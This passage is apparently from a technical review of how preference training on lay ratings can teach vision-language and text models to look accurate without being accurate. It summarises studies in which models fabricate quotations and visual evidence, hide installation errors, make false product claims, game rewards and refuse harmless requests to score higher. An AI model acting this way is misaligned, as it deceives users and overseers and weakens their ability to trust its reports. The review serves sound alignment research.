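Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on text questions that contained a user's mistaken belief. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models scored answers that endorsed the mistake higher, on average, than answers that corrected it. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made endorsement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as predicted.

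### Looking good and being good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a result that doesn't depend on particular values of $d$ and $f$. An AI system produces a sequence of states $s$, such as the steps in installing software, with a true value $G(s)$, called the return. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B$ about which states could lie behind it. The return as it looks to the rater is the average over that belief:

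$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\left[G(s')\right]$$

The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$. A developer who assumes that the rater saw everything will therefore learn $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, and train the system to maximise it. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true return of a system $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average return as it looks to raters.

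The rater can err in two directions. The overestimation error is the amount by which an outcome looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a system with a reference system. In deceptive inflation, the system has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and looks better to raters. In overjustification, it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but also a lower true return. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting reporting last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but the meeting has no time left for planning.

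The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the developer has unlimited comparisons and that training reaches the optimum. If one system looks best to raters but isn't truly best, and another is truly best but doesn't look best, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The result also covers direct preference optimisation.

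The proof is short. For any outcome, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over a system's outcomes, with bars for the averages, gives

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Compared with the truly best system $\pi^*$, the approval-trained system $\pi$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the right-hand side is larger for $\pi$. Rearranging gives

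$$\left[\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)\right] + \left[\bar{E}^-(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)\right] > 0$$

At least one bracket must be positive. A positive first bracket means deceptive inflation, and a positive second one means overjustification.

Suppose a true description of the X-ray is worth 1 and a false one 0. The rater thinks the pneumonia description, which is false, is 70% likely to be true, and the effusion description, which is true, is 50% likely. A model that switches from the effusion description to the pneumonia one raises the rater's estimate of the value by 0.2 but lowers the true value by 1. The overestimation error rises from 0 to 0.7 and the underestimation error falls from 0.5 to 0, so the switch meets both definitions. Neither definition requires intent, and the model may have no information that the pneumonia description is false.

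A closer parallel to the PhD student is a model that leaves out the effusion and instead describes the ribs and the position of the heart, which anyone can see. The rater no longer undervalues the description, but the description is now nearly useless.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant has to install two pieces of software and can hide the error message if the second installation fails. The first success earns 1 point, a failed second installation loses 5, and hiding the failure loses a further $r$. A log that doesn't mention the second installation could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. A rater who suspects a hidden failure with probability $h$ values that log at $1 - h(5+r)$, whereas a visible failure is worth −4. Hiding the error therefore earns a higher rating whenever $h < 5/(5+r)$. With $r = 1$, the rater must be more than 83% sure that a failure was hidden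 before showing the error earns the higher rating. When the researchers trained simulated assistants on such ratings, the behaviour switched at the predicted threshold.

### How an unreadable image fits the theorem

The software rater makes mistakes because the log leaves something out, but an untrained rater sees the whole X-ray and still can't interpret it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to people in this position. They represent what someone cares about as a list of weighted features, and they distinguish how strongly a feature is present from how strongly the person believes it is. In one of their examples, a person has a complete attempted proof but lacks the competence to tell whether it is correct. Similarly, a lay rater can value accuracy as much as a radiologist does and still reward the pneumonia description,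 because they believe it is accurate.

The theory fits image descriptions less well. Lang, Foote and colleagues assume that observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the system's actions. They deliberately exclude systems that tell the rater how things went, such as one that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that it is growing. A description of an X-ray is this kind of action, and it is also most of the evidence a lay rater has. Counting the description as part of the state formally avoids this problem, and the proof still works because it uses only the difference between how good an output looks and how good it is. But the theory then doesn't explain how wording changes belief. The software rater's suspicion is a fixed number, while a model that writes prose can learn phrases that make a rater less suspicious.

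In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a system whose output shapes the rater's expectations. They trained a small language model as a shopping assistant, while a larger one played a customer who couldn't see the full product details. As training went on, the customer's satisfaction rose while the real usefulness of the advice fell below zero, the score for buying nothing. In one case the assistant claimed two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated customer learned how the purchase turned out before giving a rating, usefulness rose along with satisfaction. No people took part in that training, and shoppers discover a bad purchase sooner than raters discover a missed effusion.

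The theorem also assumes that the system being trained observes the full state, but a vision-language model may read the X-ray no better than the rater does. In that case it can't achieve the truly best behaviour, and it would make some false statements whatever the raters preferred.

### Would a careful rater discount what they cannot check?

Raters who know that models can be confidently wrong might discount any claim they can't check. Lang, Foote and colleagues consider an ideal rater who knows exactly how the system behaves, understands its environment and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. For this rater, $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$, and the system gains nothing by looking better than it is. If 60% of a model's confident pneumonia reports are false, the rater treats each one as 40% likely to be true, which is right on average. The rater could even give correct feedback without seeing any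 output, by working out how well the system does overall.

The researchers call these conditions unrealistic, and preference training makes them harder to meet because it keeps changing the model. Suppose that before training, half of a model's descriptions are confident and true 70% of the time, and the other half are hedged and true 50% of the time. A rational rater who can't read the image prefers the confident ones, and the reward model learns that preference. Training then teaches the model to state everything confidently, so its confident descriptions are now true only 60% of the time. The rater made no mistake, but the reward for confidence stays the same until someone collects new ratings.

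*Relying on the Unreliable* shows how people respond to an AI's confidence when they get feedback, which raters of X-ray descriptions usually don't. In one version of a trivia game, 25 people were asked for the capitals of little-known countries and decided whether to rely on an AI agent's answer. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got feedback after every round. In the first 20 rounds, 66% of the confident answers were right, so relying on them gained points on average. The players also relied on 73% of the confident answers that were wrong.

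Developers could tell raters more about the current model, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) recommends. In the paper's experiment, people watched a simulated car drive well or crash, then chose between faster and more cautious drives. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often, but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. Anyone can recognise a car crash, but an untrained rater who saw twenty more X-ray descriptions would learn little about the model's errors unless a radiologist had marked the false ones.

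Blanket suspicion also causes problems. In a variant of the software example, the second installation will probably fail, and the best choice is to stop after the first. A rater who assumes silence hides a failure penalises stopping, so the assistant learns to attempt the second installation just to have something to show. A rater who marks down every claim they can't confirm from an X-ray would also penalise the true report of an effusion.

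Lang, Foote and colleagues also construct a case in which no rule based on appearance would select the best of three options. The best option usually leads to an outcome that looks identical to the second option's, but it occasionally leads to the third option's outcome, which looks different. A rater who favours the first appearance will choose the second option, because it produces that appearance every time, and a rater who favours the other appearance will choose the third. With X-rays, the best option might be a true reading that usually sounds assured but is sometimes hedged. Rewarding assurance would favour a false reading that always sounds assured, and rewarding hedges would favour a model that hedges everything.

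## What training on human approval did to models in experiments

Experiments on reading questions, computer programs and shopping advice mostly confirm that training on human approval can raise a model's ratings without making it more accurate, although a failed replication has weakened the best-known result. The evidence on images is thinner, and the main experiment used everyday pictures, which its raters could read.

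### Approval against correctness

The closest experiment to a direct test used text rather than images. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference training that uses a reward. It measured correctness with an answer key and collected ratings from paid evaluators working under time limits. The models trained on an automatic substitute for the human ratings, not on the ratings themselves or the answer key.

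For the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), picked one of two answers and argued for it. The team tried a task-specific reward model, trained on 8,525 human verdicts on answers of this kind, and a general one, trained on 38,716 choices between two chatbots' replies by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, a correct program had to pass every test in the benchmark, an average of 34 per problem, but the training reward required only the two easiest. This was reasonably close to what the evaluators did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, and their verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63.

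Thirty-five people from the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage beside it. To read the whole passage in that time, they would have had to read about 1,200 words a minute. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after training.

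| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape models, reports a 1.8-point drop for the general reward, compared with the 9.4-point rise in approval.

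After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged its outputs more than half the time. If the model's accuracy stayed level, the figures imply that evaluators accepted more wrong answers and also rejected more right ones, with the additional rejections equal to about 5% of all outputs. In the other two settings, nearly all the additional errors came from accepting wrong outputs.

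The calculation for the X-ray pair used a fixed detection rate, but in these results the rate fell with training. Evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before training (a false positive rate of 41%) and 35% after it. In the X-ray example, where the break-even rate is 37.5%, the same drop would turn helpful raters into harmful ones. The comparison is loose, because these evaluators judged one answer at a time. But it suggests that collecting fresh ratings, a common way to keep a reward model up to date, could make matters worse if the trained model's errors have become harder to see.

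Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, because the evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540). Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three settings, so a few gullible people didn't drive the averages.

Before training, the reading model already invented evidence, but evaluators often noticed that it was irrelevant or supported the other answer. After training, the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of figures, and an evaluator commented that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

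The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than the untrained model's, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

### Training on true correctness

To test whether the reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people evaluate 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. Training a model with a reward therefore doesn't have to make its mistakes much more convincing.

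The programming run is the cleaner comparison because the reward still came from tests, but now from a complete set. Evaluators became more confident in their verdicts, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right. In the reading run, the reward depended only on which answer the model picked, which removed the errors from the reward but also removed any reward for persuasion. Evaluators found the model's arguments unconvincing and often answered "unsure", but the run can't show how much each change contributed.

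### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading experiment with the general reward and found two serious problems in the code. The reward models were never given the passage, so they had nothing to check each argument against, much as a reward model for image descriptions can score them without using the image. The code also cut the model's training passages to about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. According to GPT-4o, more than 86% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. In the rerun, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

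Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole passage to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They conclude that the original set-up was unrealistic and probably inflated the effect. They don't dispute the general danger, which they say has already appeared in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a likely example: after OpenAI's April 2025 update, GPT-4o told a user who felt like a god and a prophet, "That's incredibly powerful."

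The replication covered only one of the three settings and involved no human evaluators, so nobody has yet repeated or refuted the false positive results. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found milder flaws. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and held programs to 384 tokens, a limit that may itself have encouraged dense code.

They also ran a version with the new model and prompts but the old, shortened passages. Accuracy stayed near chance, and they report that reward hacking, gaining a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, had already disappeared. But they counted reward hacking only where the reward rose and accuracy fell. They would not count a model that keeps guessing while its arguments grow more persuasive, although Wen's evaluators faced something close to that.

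Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model. They wanted to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long article. The original paper should have said so, and its results are poor evidence about preference training in general. They remain relevant to the X-ray pair, because an untrained rater can't read the image and the model may not be able to either. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model learns to be right when the reward can reflect the evidence and may otherwise learn to be persuasive.

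### Shopping advice

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues followed their experiments on simulated customers with a test on 200 people. Participants wanted a product with a particular feature and, like the simulated customers, had to ask the assistant about it. They rated the assistant once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product had the feature. One version of the assistant had been trained on simulated customers' immediate feedback, and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome.

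| Training feedback | First rating (of 5) | Second rating (of 5) | True usefulness | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who had only those ratings would see no reason to avoid the assistant that left people worse off than if they had bought nothing.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the product information given to the assistant. When the product sheet didn't mention the feature that the customer wanted, the assistant claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training on immediate feedback and 84.5% afterwards. When the sheet showed that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Training multiplied the odds of a false or unsupported claim by about 21 in the first case and 16 in the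 second. A vision-language model that can't make out the costophrenic angle resembles the assistant with the incomplete sheet, and training may push it harder towards unsupported claims.

The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model treated as true. What it told customers drifted away from those estimates, and they conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. If the same holds for images, a model that gives fewer true descriptions has not necessarily become worse at seeing.

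Training on approval may not always make models sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes text disproportionately more assertive. But in *Machine Bullshit*, vague qualifiers such as "studies suggest" became more common along with unsupported claims. In that experiment, a language model stood in for the raters during training and another labelled the phrases, so real customers might have rewarded a different style.

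### The first vision-language model trained this way

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, describe LLaVA-RLHF, which they call the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. Twenty-eight workers on Mechanical Turk compared 10,000 pairs of answers about everyday images for $3,000, or $5,000 including trials. The instructions told them to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only if the answers tied. In one training example, the deciding error was one anyone could check from the picture, since the answer said a cat's front paws were tucked under its chest when they were in front of it.

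The workers agreed with one another only 69% of the time, and the reward model matched their choices on 65% of held-out pairs. If each pair had one better answer and errors were independent, these figures would mean that each worker was right about 81% of the time and the reward model about 74%. A reward model that accurate is useful, but it still makes many mistakes that a model trained on it could exploit.

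In early runs the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, and the vision-language model learned to write longer answers. Sun and colleagues found that longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations, although users and automatic graders might like them better. Their remedy, Fact-RLHF, has three parts:

- The reward model receives written facts along with the image, such as five human-written captions, both when it learns from the workers' choices and when it scores new answers.
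- For questions with a known answer, the model earns 2 extra points for getting it right.
- Length usually costs points. A detailed description loses about 4.5 points for every 100 tokens, and an answer to a general question about 1.1. Complex reasoning questions instead earn a small bonus for length.

The captions let the reward model reject a claim that it couldn't have ruled out from the image alone. For an X-ray, a radiologist's report would serve the same purpose. The table shows results for the smaller of two models. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality, and MMHal-Bench has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-4 graded the answers on both, and higher scores are better.

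| Version | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain preference training | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Plain preference training made the answers look much better without improving the hallucination score. Fact-RLHF improved both, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the captions, the known answers and the length penalty. A developer therefore can't tell whether the extra facts mattered or whether shorter answers would have done as well.

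The improvement also looks smaller in the detailed results. The share of answers with a hallucination went from 67% to 68% in the smaller model and from 55% to 57% in the larger one, a difference of one or two answers. Three human evaluators still clearly preferred the trained versions, by 35 votes to 20 and by 49 to 11, with the rest tied. They may have been right, since an answer can be more helpful and still contain errors, but their preferences would be a poor guide to whether the model had stopped making things up.

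In one of the paper's examples, the answer presented as more helpful adds a detail that looks like a guess and cites false evidence for it. Asked where a photo was taken, the untrained model answers that it was at the Houston airport. The trained model names the George Bush Intercontinental Airport and says that a large sign gives the airport's name, but according to the reference answer, the sign reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas". In another example, training clearly helped. The untrained model calls the rider of a parked motorcycle a man, although there is no rider, while the trained model declines to guess.

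Sun and colleagues graded answers on the benchmark with a version of GPT-4 that couldn't see images, so it compared each answer with a list of objects and a human-written reference answer. When they checked its verdicts for two models, it agreed with people 94% of the time. But *CHiP* (2025), a later study of another training method, reports that gaps in the benchmark's annotations cause grading errors, and it used three human specialists in hallucination instead.

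Datasets of human preferences have since grown. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey, lists 120,000 examples for *MM-RLHF*, twelve times as many as for LLaVA-RLHF. Some researchers are removing the raters. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a reward model to prefer captions from the web over altered versions of them. This avoids raters' bias toward confident prose, but the reward can only be as accurate as the captions.

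### Lay ratings against expert ratings

No machine-learning study appears to have trained one model on lay ratings of specialist images and another on expert ratings of the same images. A study in a medical journal would be easier to miss. Wen and colleagues list the lack of evaluators with different skill levels as a limitation of their experiment.

Studies of medical images have come close to this comparison but have not made it. In *HSCR* (2025), AI models rather than human raters supplied the answers that a medical model learned to avoid. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used two human annotators with medical backgrounds, one of them a student, to judge the outputs of trained models. They mainly compared the outputs with existing reports and captions, which according to the paper did not require a radiologist or pathologist.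 In *Med-RewardBench*, general practitioners rated answers to test reward models, but no one trained rival models on their choices.

*Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (2025) varied the quality of the expert feedback given to algorithms that learn which option to choose in each situation. Better feedback did not always improve performance, and the effect depended on the algorithm. These tasks are too unlike image description to predict how radiologists' ratings would affect a model, but the result is a reason to test whether expert ratings help.

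The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Lay raters and radiologists would judge the same pairs of X-ray descriptions, and a developer would train one copy of a model on each group's choices. Other radiologists would then count the false statements in each copy's output. At two minutes a pair, matching LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 comparisons would take about 330 hours of radiologists' time. Including some pairs in which both descriptions sound equally confident would help show how much of any difference came from tone and how much from the lay raters' random errors.

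## Reward models that score the text and ignore the image

Replacing lay raters with radiologists would not be enough if the reward model then learned to predict the radiologists' choices without using the X-rays. Suppose the false descriptions the radiologists rated happen to mention air bronchograms more often than the true ones. A reward model can match most of the ratings by marking down descriptions that contain the phrase. It will look accurate on similar data, but it will also mark down a correct description when a patient has pneumonia with air bronchograms.

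### Matching the ratings without the images

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, looked for this shortcut using three public datasets of preferences between answers about images. They trained a reward model on each dataset, always starting from the same vision-language model. They then repeated the training and testing with the images removed, leaving only the questions and answers.

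| Dataset | Where the preferences came from | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V's judgements | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| POVID | Errors deliberately added to correct answers | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| RLHF-V | People's corrections of a model's answers | 87.0% | 85.5% |

Removing the images lowered accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points. A reward model trained with images lost only 2.8 points when tested without them, so it could make nearly all its correct choices from the text alone. Only the RLHF-V row concerns human judgements, but it shows the same pattern.

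The useful text patterns differed between datasets. The reward models with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on new examples from the dataset they had trained on, but 68.1% on the other two datasets. The model trained on POVID got 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing.

To estimate how much the text patterns contributed to this drop, Li and colleagues split the unfamiliar examples by whether each text-only copy got them right. The corresponding model with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the examples that the text-only copy got wrong. This figure probably overstates the reliance on text, because two models with the same starting point and training data will share other weaknesses, and both will be marked wrong for correct answers to mislabeled examples.

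The preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, but length alone doesn't explain the accuracy of the text-only copies, because they stayed accurate after the researchers balanced the lengths. In POVID, the added errors often introduced details unrelated to the question, so a reward model could use those details to identify the worse answer.

Style can even lead a reward model to prefer less accurate captions. In one test, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trained a scorer to prefer captions written by people over a model's captions for the same images. The scorer got only 36% on a standard benchmark and tended to pick captions with more hallucinations, apparently because it had learned what human captions sound like. The project's main method of altering captions mostly avoids this problem because the two versions of each caption share an author and a style.

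*Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) describes an attempt to stop a model from citing findings from brain MRI scans when it had no basis for them. The researchers rejected every answer that mentioned MRI findings, without checking whether the findings were real. After training, the model's score rose from 0.153 to 0.459 when it had only text, but fell from 0.723 to 0.477 when it had the full set of text and images. The rule penalised a way of writing, so the model may also have lost some legitimate use of the scans.

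### Giving more weight to choices that wording can't explain

Li and colleagues' remedy is to train the reward model and its text-only copy side by side and use the copy's failures to decide which examples matter. For each example, let $L$ be the reward model's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that was actually preferred. Let $L_t$ be the same quantity for the text-only copy. The example's weight in training is

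$$w = \frac{L_t}{L_t + L}$$

Suppose a radiologist chose the plain effusion description over the confident pneumonia one. The text-only copy, which has learned that confident descriptions usually win, gave that choice a probability of 20%, while the reward model gave it 60%. The losses are 1.61 and 0.51, so the weight is 0.76. If the text-only copy had given the choice 90%, its loss would be 0.11 and the weight only 0.17. Training therefore concentrates on choices that go against the usual wording patterns. The developer discards the text-only copy after training, so the finished reward model needs no extra compute to run.

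Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The researchers also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to a question. On MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, answers chosen by the ordinary RLHF-V reward model scored 39.9, below the vision-language model's 43.4 without selection. Answers chosen by the reweighted version scored 44.5. On a hallucination test, the two versions had similar scores (3.55 and 3.61), and both beat no selection (3.26).

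### Why unreadable images make the shortcut more attractive

Li and colleagues name medical images and technical diagrams as cases where a preference for long, descriptive captions would fail badly. A further problem is that raters who can't read an image choose based on the wording, so a reward model can predict their choices almost as well without using the image.

The invented raters from the earlier X-ray calculation illustrate how large this effect could be. They detect the false description with probability $d$ and otherwise choose the confident one 80% of the time. Suppose each pair has one true and one false description, one is confident and the other hedged, and the confident one is true half the time. A confident description then wins with probability $0.8(1-d)$ if it is false and $d + 0.8(1-d)$ if it is true. The table compares the best possible predictions of the raters' choices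 by a model that reads only the text and by one that also reads X-rays perfectly.

| Detection rate | Best accuracy, text alone | Best accuracy, text and image | Loss removed by the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 71% | 71% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 62% | 80% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 95% | 73% |

With a detection rate of 0.3, perfect vision would not improve the reward model's accuracy, because raters are more likely to prefer the confident description whether or not it is true. The image still reduces the training loss slightly by showing when they are much more likely to prefer it, but that is a weak training signal for a skill as hard as reading X-rays. A developer who tested the reward model on more ratings from the same people would see no sign of the problem.

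Reweighting can't fix this, because if the raters notice nothing, the reward model and its text-only copy should make the same predictions. $L$ then equals $L_t$, every weight is one half, and training proceeds as before. The method needs raters who at least sometimes looked at the image and understood it.

The reward model may also be unable to read the image. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tested nine vision-language models that judge other models' answers. They edited images such as charts so that a false claim about the original became true, left the text unchanged, and checked whether the verdict changed. On the two larger test sets, the typical judge changed its verdict for only about half of the edits involving details it could otherwise read.

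But an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that a judge ignores images, because it may have been unable to detect the edit. One judge never changed its verdict on 22 science questions, yet it identified the planted error in the original image every time. For X-rays, a developer would need to test whether the reward model can detect a blunted angle before concluding that it ignores the image. Some reward models do use images. *Grounding the Score* (2026) describes one that checks the visual facts behind each step of an argument, and its overall score fell by 12.5 points when its judge had no access to the image.

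### Comparing images as well as answers

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but it can also learn from the text and ignore the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, trained a small vision-language model called Bunny on 10,000 preferences, once with the images and once without. The version trained without images did about as well, and possibly slightly better, on MMHal-Bench, the hallucination test used for LLaVA-RLHF. The preferences came from an AI model, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human ratings, although the method is the same whoever supplies the preferences.

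Their alternative, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image changes. Write $m$ for the image, $q$ for the question, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The implicit reward for an answer measures how much training has raised its probability:

$$r(m,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)}$$

With $m_l$ for a damaged copy of the image and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which turns a gap in reward into a probability, the loss to minimise is

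$$-\log\sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w) - r(m,q,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w) - r(m_l,q,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w) - \delta\big)$$

The first term is ordinary direct preference optimisation. The second trains the model to assign the preferred answer more reward with the real image than with the damaged one. Because the words are identical in both cases, any reward for confident prose alone cancels out. The third, called an anchor, keeps the preferred answer's reward above a fixed value $\delta$, normally zero. Without it, training can widen the gap between two answers while making both less likely.

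The damaged image was a random crop of less than 20% of the original. Substituting an unrelated image worked less well, probably because the mismatch was too easy to notice.

| Bunny, tested on MMHal-Bench | Score (of 6) | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.11 | 58% |
| Ordinary direct preference optimisation | 2.28 | 56% |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 42% |
| mDPO without the image comparison | 2.36 | 53% |
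| mDPO without the anchor | 2.50 | 48% |

The image comparison accounts for most of the improvement. The largest gain was on questions with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 with the ordinary method to 4.17, although the benchmark has only about a dozen such questions. On another benchmark, however, Bunny's descriptions covered 67.4% of the objects in the images, compared with 74.1% under the ordinary method, so some of the drop in hallucinations may have come from describing less.

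mDPO helped much less with medical images. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, compared methods on medical questions and chest X-ray reports, using reference answers and edited text instead of human ratings. Across two models, mDPO's average score was only 0.4 and 1.1 points above that of ordinary direct preference optimisation.

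The paper's method, FIRE-MPO, blurs the relevant lesion with noise instead of cropping the image at random, and rewards only the words that differ between two answers, such as "left" and "right". It beat ordinary direct preference optimisation by 5.3 and 4.7 points. An earlier method that also focuses on the differing words but uses no damaged images gained 3.7 and 2.5 points over the same baseline, so much of the benefit seems to come from focusing on the medically important words.

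mDPO also takes the rater's choice as given. If a lay rater prefers the false pneumonia description, the second term trains the model to link that description more closely to this particular X-ray. The model would then be paying attention to the image and learning the wrong reading of it.

### Automatic rewards and fabricated evidence

Several 2026 experiments found related shortcuts in training with automatic rewards, where a program or another model scores each answer without using human preferences. The broadest is *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its main test gives a model an image and a request, which the model must answer if harmless and refuse if risky. The experiments also used questions about charts. A much larger vision-language model judged whether the trained model's answers were reward hacking, so the rates below depend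 on the larger model's judgement.

They describe three kinds of hacking. In decision hacking, the model makes the choice that gets the highest reward, such as refusing a harmless request. In evidence hacking, it cites visual details that aren't in the image or that have no bearing on its answer. For example, one model answered a chart question correctly but invented the visual evidence. In reward-form hacking, the model settles on a fixed phrase or format that scores well whatever the image shows.

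The simplest reward, called outcome-only, scored only whether the model refused. For a risky request, refusing earned 3 points and answering lost 3. For a harmless one, answering earned 1.5 and refusing lost 1.5. A model that can't tell whether a request is risky therefore scores higher on average by refusing whenever it thinks the chance of risk is above one in three. The answer-aware reward reduced this imbalance and added credit for using words from a reference answer. The evidence-aware reward also gave credit for naming things on a list of the image's contents and penalised words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

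| Model size (parameters) | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Each figure is the share of answers judged to be hacking on requests with clear labels. Larger models hacked less, but the outcome-only reward still made the largest model's answers worse than before training on 54.9% of requests, compared with 26.4% for the answer-aware reward. In several settings, hacking was more common among answers whose reward had risen than among answers overall, so training did more than fail to remove old mistakes.

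Checking the evidence by keyword made hacking slightly more common at all four sizes, by about ten answers or fewer out of 320 each time. A model can earn points for keywords by naming objects in the image without saying anything useful about them. A rater who recognises the phrase "costophrenic angle" but can't find the angle on an X-ray would reward descriptions in much the same way.

When another vision-language model checked the evidence instead, the hacking rate on chart questions fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that a reliable check helps and an unreliable one harms. That is plausible, but the keyword result came from a different task. On the charts, the same large model also supplied part of the training reward and judged the results, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce answers which that judge scores highly.

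They also compared three training algorithms under an extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and usually took away a point for anything else. The hacking rate was 48–53% with GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same question, and 67–68% with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% in the 2-billion-parameter model to 45.5% in the 8-billion-parameter one. No developer would use such a reward, and the algorithms may rank differently under rewards with subtler flaws.

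### Making the image necessary

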